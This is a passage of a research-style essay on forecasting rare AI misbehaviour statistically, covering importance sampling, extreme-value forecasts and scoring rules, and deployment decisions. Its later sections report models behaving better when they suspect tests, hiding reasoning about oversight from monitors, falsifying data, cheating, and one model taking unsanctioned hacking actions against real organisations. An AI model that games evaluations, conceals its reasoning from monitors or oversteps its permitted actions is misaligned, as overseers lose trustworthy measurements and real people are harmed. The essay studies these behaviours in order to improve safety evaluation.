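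Adding safeguards can lower the failure rate, but it does not make the rate easier to establish. If each of two filters misses one harmful reply in 1,000, only one in a million gets past both, provided the filters fail independently. If the second filter instead misses a tenth of what the first one misses, one in 10,000 gets through. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several versions of a program side by side, arguing that experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently when the failure rates at stake are so low.

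Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that critical software often has to meet requirements beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that scientists can justify "relatively modest".

### Using prior evidence

The usual reply is that a test is seldom the only evidence. Zhao says established software reliability methods include using evidence from earlier versions and drawing conservative inferences from incomplete prior knowledge.

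Suppose that before a test, engineers are 90% sure that a model fails in no more than one in 10 million conversations. The model then completes 300,000 test conversations without a failure. From the test alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 100 failures in 10 million. A conservative assessor combines the test with the engineers' belief, but assigns the remaining 10% probability to whichever higher failure rate makes the expected failure rate highest. That rate is about one in 300,000, because a much higher rate would probably have produced a failure in the test and a much lower one would raise the expected rate less. The expected failure rate is then about 2.3 in 10 million.

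If the engineers were only 50% sure, the same calculation would give about 10 in 10 million. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on their confidence, which they have to justify. For a simple control program, they might point to its design or to years of use. For a language model, the best evidence is probably its predecessors' record, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that make that record a poor guide.

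As Zhao stresses, the result holds only for a particular pattern of use, whatever the prior evidence. For example, a bound derived from ordinary chat does not apply to use in a chemistry laboratory.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test that finds no failures can still help a developer forecast them. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that drew a safe reply might have drawn a harmful one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. If the highest of these probabilities rises steadily as the test includes more prompts, a developer can forecast how high it will be in a deployment with many more.

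They found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability approximately follows a power law, shrinking by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the logarithm shrinks by a third each time:

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Base-10 logarithm | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | measured |
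| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | −2.67 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | −1.78 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | −1.19 | forecast |

No prompt in the test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but the developer can expect at least one of the next million prompts to have a much higher chance.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and the logarithms of how often prompts exceed them. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, which shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern here is the Gumbel distribution.

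To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results for larger sets. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
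|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability (from 1,000 prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, and an error of 0.76 is a factor of about 6. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average to bring the overall average to 1.7, although the large misses were mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The tail method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which is an advantage because underestimates give false reassurance.

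Most of these tests measured the chance of one fixed sentence containing instructions, which software can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. A user could get the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, and checked them for a telling keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

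The method has made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test used, for instance from 100 to 100,000. Jones and colleagues think it could go further, but they did not check it on billions of prompts. Their test prompts and later prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt after each refusal. The forecasts have no margins of error, and each relies on only ten scores from one test, so chance could change the slope of the fitted line.

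### Importance sampling

Sampling hundreds of replies to every prompt is expensive, and most of them are safe. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to its weight:

weight = chance of the reply from the real model / chance of the reply from the altered model

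Here is a simple case with only three possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | Real model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not needed |
| Harmful reply A | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.002% | 30% | 0.000067 |

The real model gives a harmful reply 0.01% of the time, so 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful replies about 95% of the time. If 500 samples from the altered model include 110 of A and 140 of B, the estimate is (110 × 0.0004 + 140 × 0.000067) / 500, or 0.0107%, which is within 7% of the true rate.

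The method is correct on average but can still mislead. Suppose the real model also gives a third harmful reply, C, 0.01% of the time, and the altered model gives it no more often. The true risk is 0.02%. About 95% of the time, 500 samples will miss C and the estimate will be close to 0.01%. Otherwise, C will appear and push the estimate to around 0.2% or more. The estimate will therefore usually be too low if the altered model misbehaves often but rarely in some of the ways the real model does.

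In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often random text of a given kind would make a small model choose a particular next word. They picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method had to estimate the same probabilities from about 65,000 runs. Two versions of importance sampling did best.

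A second approach extrapolates from the numbers inside the model without looking for an input that causes the failure. The best version splits the model's internal state into two parts and treats them as independent, so that 65,000 observations give about 4 billion combinations. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the split makes the parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, which can bias the estimate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the approach because some failures may be too hard to find by searching. Similarly, it is infeasible to find an input that a good cryptographic hash function turns into a chosen output, but easy to calculate the probability that a random input will produce that output.

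In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole replies. They made five open models less likely to refuse by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate risks of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

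Their results also show that a single reply reveals little about a model's risk of giving a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 tries at each request, 74% had produced at least one. The wording of a request mattered even more. Another model, Phi-4, had an estimated risk of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. An ordinary rewording raised that risk to 19%.

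The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have, and it relies on a grader that can make mistakes. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm a risk of one in a million.

Other researchers change which prompts they sample instead of changing the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs tend to cause errors, samples more of them, and reweights the results. For models that were wrong between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time, its estimates had a standard error of about 1% of the error rate. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily in a deployment simulation and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, though this could still miss failures that come from new abilities.

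Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a very long reply, 10% of those produce one twice as long, and 10% of those produce one twice as long again, the last group makes up one prompt in 1,000. An evaluator can estimate each 10% from a modest sample, starting each new stage from the prompts that passed the previous one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' weights. They generated the prompts from random numbers, and say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a scale of severity, and some failures may not have one: a model that leaks a password may show no milder sign beforehand.

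### Scores that still work for rare events

Once a developer has made such forecasts, it needs a suitable way to score them. Meteorologists found that the usual scores for yes-or-no warnings shrink towards zero as events become rarer, even when the warnings remain far better than chance. Imagine a monitor that raises as many alarms as there are harmful replies, and catches half as many of them each time the harm becomes a hundred times rarer:

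| Frequency of harm | Hit rate | Gilbert's score | Peirce's score | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.5% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Meteorologists developed the index in the last column for rare events. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, it is

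(ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*)

The index is 0 for random alarms and 1 for a monitor that catches everything. It stays nearly constant here because it measures how slowly the hit rate falls as alarms become rarer. That makes it useful for comparing monitors, but a high value does not mean a monitor is good enough to rely on. The monitor in the last row misses seven out of eight harmful replies.

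For forecasts of rates, Wu and Hilton used a proper score called the Itakura–Saito loss:

true rate / forecast rate − ln(true rate / forecast rate) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio between the true rate and the forecast rate, so common behaviours do not dominate the average as they do with the log score. A forecast ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4, whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. This should appeal to a regulator who worries most about forecasts that are too low. However, Wu and Hilton, who used this loss to score estimates of rare model outputs, could compare each estimate with a rate measured on billions of inputs. A developer has far fewer replies to count, and if it expects only one or two failures among them, the score will depend largely on luck.

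### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasts after a disaster, when they want to know who predicted it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that this makes bad forecasters look good. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared three forecasters. The first used all the available information, the second always forecast the long-run average, and the third, called the "extremist", added a large amount to the best forecast.

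| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% only | Proper score for high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

Lower scores are better in every column. The extremist is by far the worst overall but scores best if we look only at the highest outcomes. The score in the last column also concentrates on high values, but it uses the probability each forecaster gave to them on every occasion, including those when nothing extreme happened, and the extremist comes last again. Such special scores are not always necessary, because in some of the simulations the ordinary log score was better at identifying the right forecast.

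The dilemma can have serious consequences for forecasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

An AI incident could lead people to judge forecasters on that incident alone. Suppose that one evaluator gives each of 100 possible severe failures a 1% chance, another gives each a 50% chance, and one of them happens. On that failure alone, the second evaluator has the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.98 (lower is better). Averaged over all 100, the first scores 0.01 and the second still scores 0.25. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting cases by outcome is enough to bias the assessment. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting by forecast instead. An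 investigator would then look up every possible failure to which the developer had given a 1% chance and count how many occurred.

### Catastrophes that can happen only once

This remedy requires a record that includes some disasters. Some behaviour may be so catastrophic that a single case would be unacceptable, as Wu and Hilton point out, and the worst case would leave no one alive to score the forecast.

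If one forecaster gives each new model a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe and another gives it 0.01%, the second will have the better score after 20 safe releases under any of the usual proper scoring rules, whatever the true chance was. But those releases are only slight evidence for the second forecaster, because they had an 82% chance of happening if the first was right and a 99.8% chance if the second was. Anyone able to read the record will also find no catastrophe in it, since a catastrophe of this kind would leave no one able to read it. This selection of outcomes always favours forecasters who give low probabilities, which is the opposite of the bias in the forecaster's dilemma.

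A developer can instead forecast less severe events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model's attempts to switch off its monitoring, or failures of the safeguards in drills. These can happen often enough for the forecasts to build up a track record. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from them, the developer must still assume how the failures combine, and it cannot check that assumption, just as Butler and Finelli could not check that separate programs fail independently. It should therefore publish any estimate for the catastrophe separately from the forecasts that have a track record, and state the assumptions behind that estimate.

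## When the model reacts to being tested

The most serious objection to forecasting AI behaviour is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Every method so far, from counting harassing replies to extrapolating from the riskiest prompts, assumes that a model behaves in a test as it will in use. Meteorologists can safely assume the equivalent because the atmosphere does not react to forecasters, but a language model reads everything an evaluator gives it. If it does behave better in tests, the forecast rate of bad behaviour will be too low, and a larger test will only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

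Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition, or stated suspicion, that it is being tested. This section uses words such as "suspect" and "believe" as shorthand. For a forecast, it matters whether signs of a test change the model's behaviour, not whether the model has beliefs.

### How the forecast fails

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies when it believes nobody is watching, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of its replies, its overall rate per 100,000 is

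100 × (1 − *s*)

A model might show a behaviour at a fixed rate when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, the behaviour can appear in only 1% of test prompts but in 95% of real conversations. A forecast based on the test results will then be too low by a factor of 95, even if the graders count correctly.

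Few models would be so consistent. If the rate is *a* when the model suspects a test and *b* when it does not, the overall rate is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

A model's awareness of being tested makes the forecast wrong only if the model suspects a test at different rates in testing and in real use, and also behaves differently when it suspects one. Measuring how often models recognise tests therefore addresses only the first condition.

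The same reasoning weakens the bound given by the rule of three. If a model recognised 99% of a million clean test conversations as tests, only the remaining 10,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound for that behaviour rises from 0.3 to 30 per 100,000.

### Recognising a test and saying so

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. First, they gave a finished transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, the detector, and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. Second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks for conduct such as deception. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. The traditional tests ranged from scheming scenarios to a mathematics competition.

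| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations largely involved schoolwork or people trying out the model's abilities.

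Simulated deployments were much closer to real use, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures. The detector would therefore have labelled at most about 14% of simulated conversations as tests. If GPT-5.2 had behaved perfectly in every conversation the detector would have labelled a test, a forecast from simulation would have been only about 9% too low, whereas a forecast from the traditional tests would have been too low by a factor of at least 86.

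This is good evidence for simulation, but it comes from an easy case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and it may detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

A detector's ability to spot tests also differs from a model's own suspicion. The detector sees the whole transcript and is asked whether it shows a test, while the model being tested has a task to do and nobody asks it whether the task is real. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every alignment test when asked, but stated a suspicion in at most about a quarter of them. In the others, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or may have considered it without writing it down. The detector's score shows roughly how much information a model could exploit, and stated suspicion shows how often the model mentions that information,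 but neither shows how often the model acts on it.

A drop in stated suspicion can also have a bad cause. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the company's o3 model through training. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming (reasoning about tests and oversight) fell from 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of its reasoning.

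Anthropic tries to get round this by having an investigator use tools that interpret the model's internal activity. A judge then scores whether a suspicion of being tested influenced a definite choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This measure is closer to what a forecaster needs, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can use the 43% to correct a forecast without *a* and *b*.

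### Awareness in later models

The evidence from models released after GPT-5.2 is less reassuring. When OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra for coding inside the company, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks. The figure was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original, real tasks. A mixture of models did the original tasks, so these figures don't separate the effect of the simulation from Astra's readiness to voice such suspicions in any setting. OpenAI could separate the two by measuring how often Astra shows this awareness in real use.

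Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before its release, found far more awareness of being tested. Astra stated that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it judged that because Astra showed so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

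The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more extreme result in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may not have concluded that it was, but at that rate, 500 runs would leave only about 20 in which it had not raised the question, too few to show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

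*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

OpenAI replies that suspicion did not produce Astra's good result. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model stated a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. OpenAI adds that rates of metagaming were almost identical in simulation and in real use.

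The reply works well for suspicion that Astra stated, since about nine-tenths of the tasks remained after the exclusion, but it doesn't cover suspicion that Astra did not write down. The two models differ by only 39 tasks out of 54,218, so unstated suspicion in 39 tasks could account for the whole difference, provided Astra would otherwise have misbehaved in them. Suspicion may be most likely in such tasks, because a model about to do something drastic issues unusual commands, and the tool simulator has few real examples of their results to imitate.

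Astra's less revealing reasoning may have hidden misbehaviour from the monitor, and may also have hidden any suspicion that the model was being tested. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's comparison is worth making, but it will become less informative if these properties keep weakening.

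### Whether suspicion improves behaviour

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in real use, whereas we have so far assumed that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. They compared what agents did in the tests, for example when they met a warning or a restriction, with comparable decisions in real use. Forecasts based on those tests would have been too pessimistic.

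Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it mistakes the test for one of persistence.

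A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. Its cheating fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also partly reveals what the test is for, which may explain why it had more effect than Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement. If the effect is real, a forecast of Fable 5.2's cheating based on tests it always recognised could be too low by a factor of about five.

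Suspicion can also accompany much worse behaviour. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

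A developer should treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. A model that wrongly concludes in a test that its targets are simulated may reach the same conclusion about a customer's network.

### When people react to the forecast

A forecast can also change the outcome without the model detecting anything. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions performative when acting on them influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

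With AI, the commonest case may be a developer who sees a bad forecast and fixes the problem. Suppose a model would produce 60 harassing replies per 100,000 if nobody did anything, and that every unit in the published forecast prompts enough repair work to lower the real rate by half a unit:

real rate = 60 − ½ × forecast

A forecast of 60 leads to a real rate of 30. If the forecaster publishes 30 for the next, similar model, the rate will be 45, and publishing 45 after that leads to 37.5. The forecasts settle at 40, the only forecast that comes true once people have acted on it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. They prove that repeated updating leads to one if the score is mathematically well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions. In this example, the real rate must change by less than one unit for each unit of change in the forecast.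 If it fell by 1.5 units for each unit the forecast rose, the forecasts would swing more widely each time, for instance from 20 to 30, 15, 37.5 and 3.75.

In the first sequence, the forecast of 60 was the least accurate but led to the least harassment. A developer judged only on accuracy would have a reason not to fix a fault once its rate matched the forecast.

Storm warnings are a partial parallel. If people heed a warning and leave the coast, fewer of them drown, and a forecast of the number of deaths turns out too high. But the warning doesn't change the wind, so meteorologists can still verify the wind forecast. An AI developer has no such unaffected quantity to check, because repairs change the rate of misbehaviour itself. The developer can approximate one by keeping the unrepaired model and running it, in simulation, on conversations collected after release. It should also issue a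 new forecast for the repaired model.

Repairs can also have a slower effect. Developers often turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests, then improve later models until they pass. OpenAI researchers studying metagaming point out that this may favour models that misbehave only when they expect not to be caught, because misbehaviour that goes uncaught never becomes a test.

Users adapt too, which can change how often a model makes errors. Suppose a model invents facts in 100 of every 100,000 answers to easy questions and 1,000 of every 100,000 answers to hard ones. If 10% of questions are hard, its overall rate is 190 per 100,000. If people read this figure, trust the model more and start asking hard questions 30% of the time, the rate rises to 370, although the model has not changed. Williams and colleagues point out that world events can also change what people ask.

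Attackers adapt deliberately, and someone who finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals can reuse it and share it. Last month's conversations won't include tricks discovered since then. Attackers can also keep trying. OpenAI's report on Astra describes tests by the company Gray Swan in which attackers hid instructions in material that the model would read. With 15 attempts at each scenario, they had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer should forecast the chance that an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts, and keep this forecast separate from the rate for ordinary use.

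A developer that forecasts a high enough rate of misbehaviour may withhold the model, and then there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. Weather services don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't affect the weather. Suppose ten models would each misbehave 50 times in 100,000 replies, and the developer forecasts 25 for five of them and 100 for the other five. If it releases only models with forecasts below 60, its record will consist of five forecasts that were each half the true rate. A reader would conclude that the method always understates the danger, although it overstated it for the five withheld models. The developer should therefore publish its forecasts for withheld models too, and if its own staff use those models, it can check the forecasts against that use.

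### Checks that could expose the problem

The most direct check on evaluation awareness is to compare misbehaviour before and after release separately for replies with and without a stated suspicion. In this invented example, the rates are per 100,000 replies:

| | Share of simulated replies | Simulated rate | Share of real replies | Real rate, case A | Real rate, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
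| Suspicion stated | 10% | 10 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| No suspicion stated | 90% | 50 | 99% | 50 | 120 |
| All replies | | 46 | | 49.6 | 118.9 |

In case A, the forecast of 46 was slightly too low only because the simulation aroused more suspicion than real use does. In case B, even when the model stated no suspicion, it misbehaved more than twice as often in real use as in the simulation. Either it recognised the simulation without saying so, or the simulation had some other fault. The developer can investigate by comparing the previous model's simulated and real rates in the same way. If both models show the gap, faulty software is the likelier cause, whereas a gap only in the new model would point towards awareness of the simulation.

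Most of the evidence will usually have to come from replies in which the model does not state a suspicion that it is being tested. Of 100,000 real replies, only 1,000 would contain a stated suspicion. If the model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, there is about a 10% chance of finding even one case among those 1,000.

Before release, a developer can also measure the effect of suspicion by adding a line to a random half of its simulated prompts, telling the model that the conversation is a test and what the test is for. The difference in the rate between the two halves estimates this effect, but the estimate will be too small if the model already suspected a test in the other half.

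Evaluators can also forecast a model's awareness of being tested. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would say it was being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 2.2. In this case simulation clearly beat the baseline, which was GPT-5.2's rate of 10.3. A large error in this forecast would be a reason to distrust the others.

These checks work only where somebody can measure what happens in real use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and temporary chats, where a model might most reasonably infer that nobody will review what it does. OpenAI's researchers give a similar example of a model that concludes its actions are less likely to be logged because the data is sensitive. If a model misbehaved only in such places, the forecast and the measured rate would agree, but both would be too low. Business customers could cover some of this gap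 by running the developer's graders on their own records and reporting only the counts.

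## Deciding on release with a forecast that may be wrong

A developer must decide whether to release a model before anyone knows if the forecast was right. People who use weather forecasts face the same problem every day, and meteorologists have a simple model of how these people should decide.

### The cost-loss model

Suppose a fruit grower can pay *C* to protect an orchard from frost, and would lose *L* if frost came and the orchard was unprotected. If the chance of frost is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The grower should therefore protect the orchard whenever *pL* is greater than *C*, which means whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

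Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of this ratio: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A grower with a ratio of 0.05 should act on a 6% chance of frost, even though the precaution will probably be unnecessary. If protection prevents only part of the loss, *L* is that part.

A developer can use the same rule for a filter that blocks harassing replies before users see them. Say the filter costs 4,000 units per 100,000 replies, including the cost of blocking harmless replies by mistake. A harassing reply does 100 units of harm if it reaches a user. The filter catches 80% of harassing replies, so it prevents an average of 80 units of harm for each one the model writes. The filter is worth using if the model writes more than 4,000 / 80 = 50 harassing replies per 100,000.

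For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast a rate of 36.5 and measured 63.4. With these invented figures, a developer who trusted the forecast would have left the filter off and caused 6,340 units of harm per 100,000 replies. With the filter on, the total would have been 5,268 units, made up of 4,000 for the filter and 1,268 for the remaining harm, so the forecast's error would have added 1,072 units. If the filter had added only 2,400 units, the threshold would have been 30. Both the forecast and the measured rate would then have led the developer to turn the filter on, and the error would have added nothing.

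### Why a better score can be worth less

For a choice like this, an error matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. With the threshold at 50, a forecast of 48 would have had better Brier and log scores than a forecast of 90, because 48 is closer to 63.4. But only the forecast of 90 would have led the developer to switch the filter on.

Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, give a real example from a motorway in northern England. Two providers forecast snow there for the same 77 cold nights. The costs below assume that treating the road costs £20,000 a night:

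| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 15 |
| False alarms | 7 | 15 |
| Misses | 7 | 1 |
| Correct forecasts of no snow | 54 | 46 |
| Percentage correct | 82% | 79% |
| Total cost if each miss costs £160,000 | £1.44 million | £0.76 million |
| Total cost if each miss costs £40,000 | £0.60 million | £0.64 million |

Provider A was right more often, but if a miss costs the higher amount, using its forecasts would have left the highway authority £680,000 worse off than using Provider B's. If a miss costs the lower amount, A is the better choice, and using B's forecasts is no better than never treating the road. Baldwin and Kain found the same pattern in a model of misplaced rain forecasts in *Examining the Sensitivity of Various Performance Measures*. Users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 did best with a forecaster who predicted rain too often, while users with a ratio of 0.5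 did best with one who predicted it too rarely. Doswell and Brooks point out in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that even a service that was always wrong would be valuable to anyone who prepared for the opposite.

Probabilities reduce this conflict, because each user can apply a different threshold to the same forecast. The Brier skill score then equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real users' ratios are not spread evenly, and Richardson thinks low ones are more common. He found that forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but gave the users who benefited most about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. Anyone guarding against rare and damaging misbehaviour by an AI system is also likely to have a low ratio, so an average score may be a poor guide to how useful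 a forecast is to them.

### Turning past errors into a margin

The US National Hurricane Center (2026) uses its past errors to show how far a storm may stray from the forecast track. Its maps show a cone that encloses a circle for each forecast time. For the 2026 season, the centre sized each circle to contain two-thirds of its official forecast errors from 2021 to 2025, the previous five years. In the Atlantic, the radius is 39 nautical miles one day ahead, 95 three days ahead and 200 five days ahead. The middle of a storm should therefore fall outside a given circle about a third of the time. In 2026 the centre also introduced an experimental cone made of ellipses, which should contain the middle of the storm 90% of the time.

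A developer can build a margin in the same way by dividing each measured rate in its record by the rate it had forecast. Suppose it has promised to keep harassment below 60 per 100,000 replies, and forecasts 20. If nine out of ten past rates were no more than 2.5 times their forecasts, the upper figure is 2.5 times 20, or 50, and the model passes. If the factor was 5, the upper figure is 100 and the model fails. With that worse record, the developer would need a forecast below 12 to pass.

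The developer can use the cost-loss model to decide what share of its past errors the margin should cover. If holding the AI model back for repairs costs 1 unit and breaking the promise costs 10, the developer should hold it back when the chance of breaking the promise is above 10%, so the margin should cover 90% of past errors. If breaking the promise costs 50 units, the margin should cover 98%.

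A high-percentage margin requires a long record of past errors. If future errors resemble past ones, the chance that the next error is larger than all *n* earlier ones is 1 / (*n* + 1). The developer therefore needs at least nine past errors for a 90% margin and 49 for a 98% margin. Twenty behaviours forecast for a single release provide less evidence than twenty separate releases, because one fault in the simulation can affect them all. The margin must also be based on the large errors rather than the typical one. OpenAI's median error was a factor of 1.5, but its worst was a factor of 21.

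The hurricane centre's circles are the same size for every storm in a season, even unusual ones. A margin based on past releases likewise doesn't account for new abilities, so when a model has one, the developer has to use judgement to widen the margin.

### Where caution belongs

Underestimating harm is usually worse than overestimating it, but weighting the score to penalise underestimates can make it improper. Deliberate exaggeration also achieves little once there is a record. If the developer in the example always doubled its honest forecast, it would announce 40 instead of 20, but its past errors would shrink from a factor of 2.5 to 1.25, so the upper figure would still be 50.

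The margin also corrects for a developer that always halves its forecasts, since 10 × 5 is again 50. It does not protect against a developer that is honest for several releases and then understates the rate for an especially profitable one.

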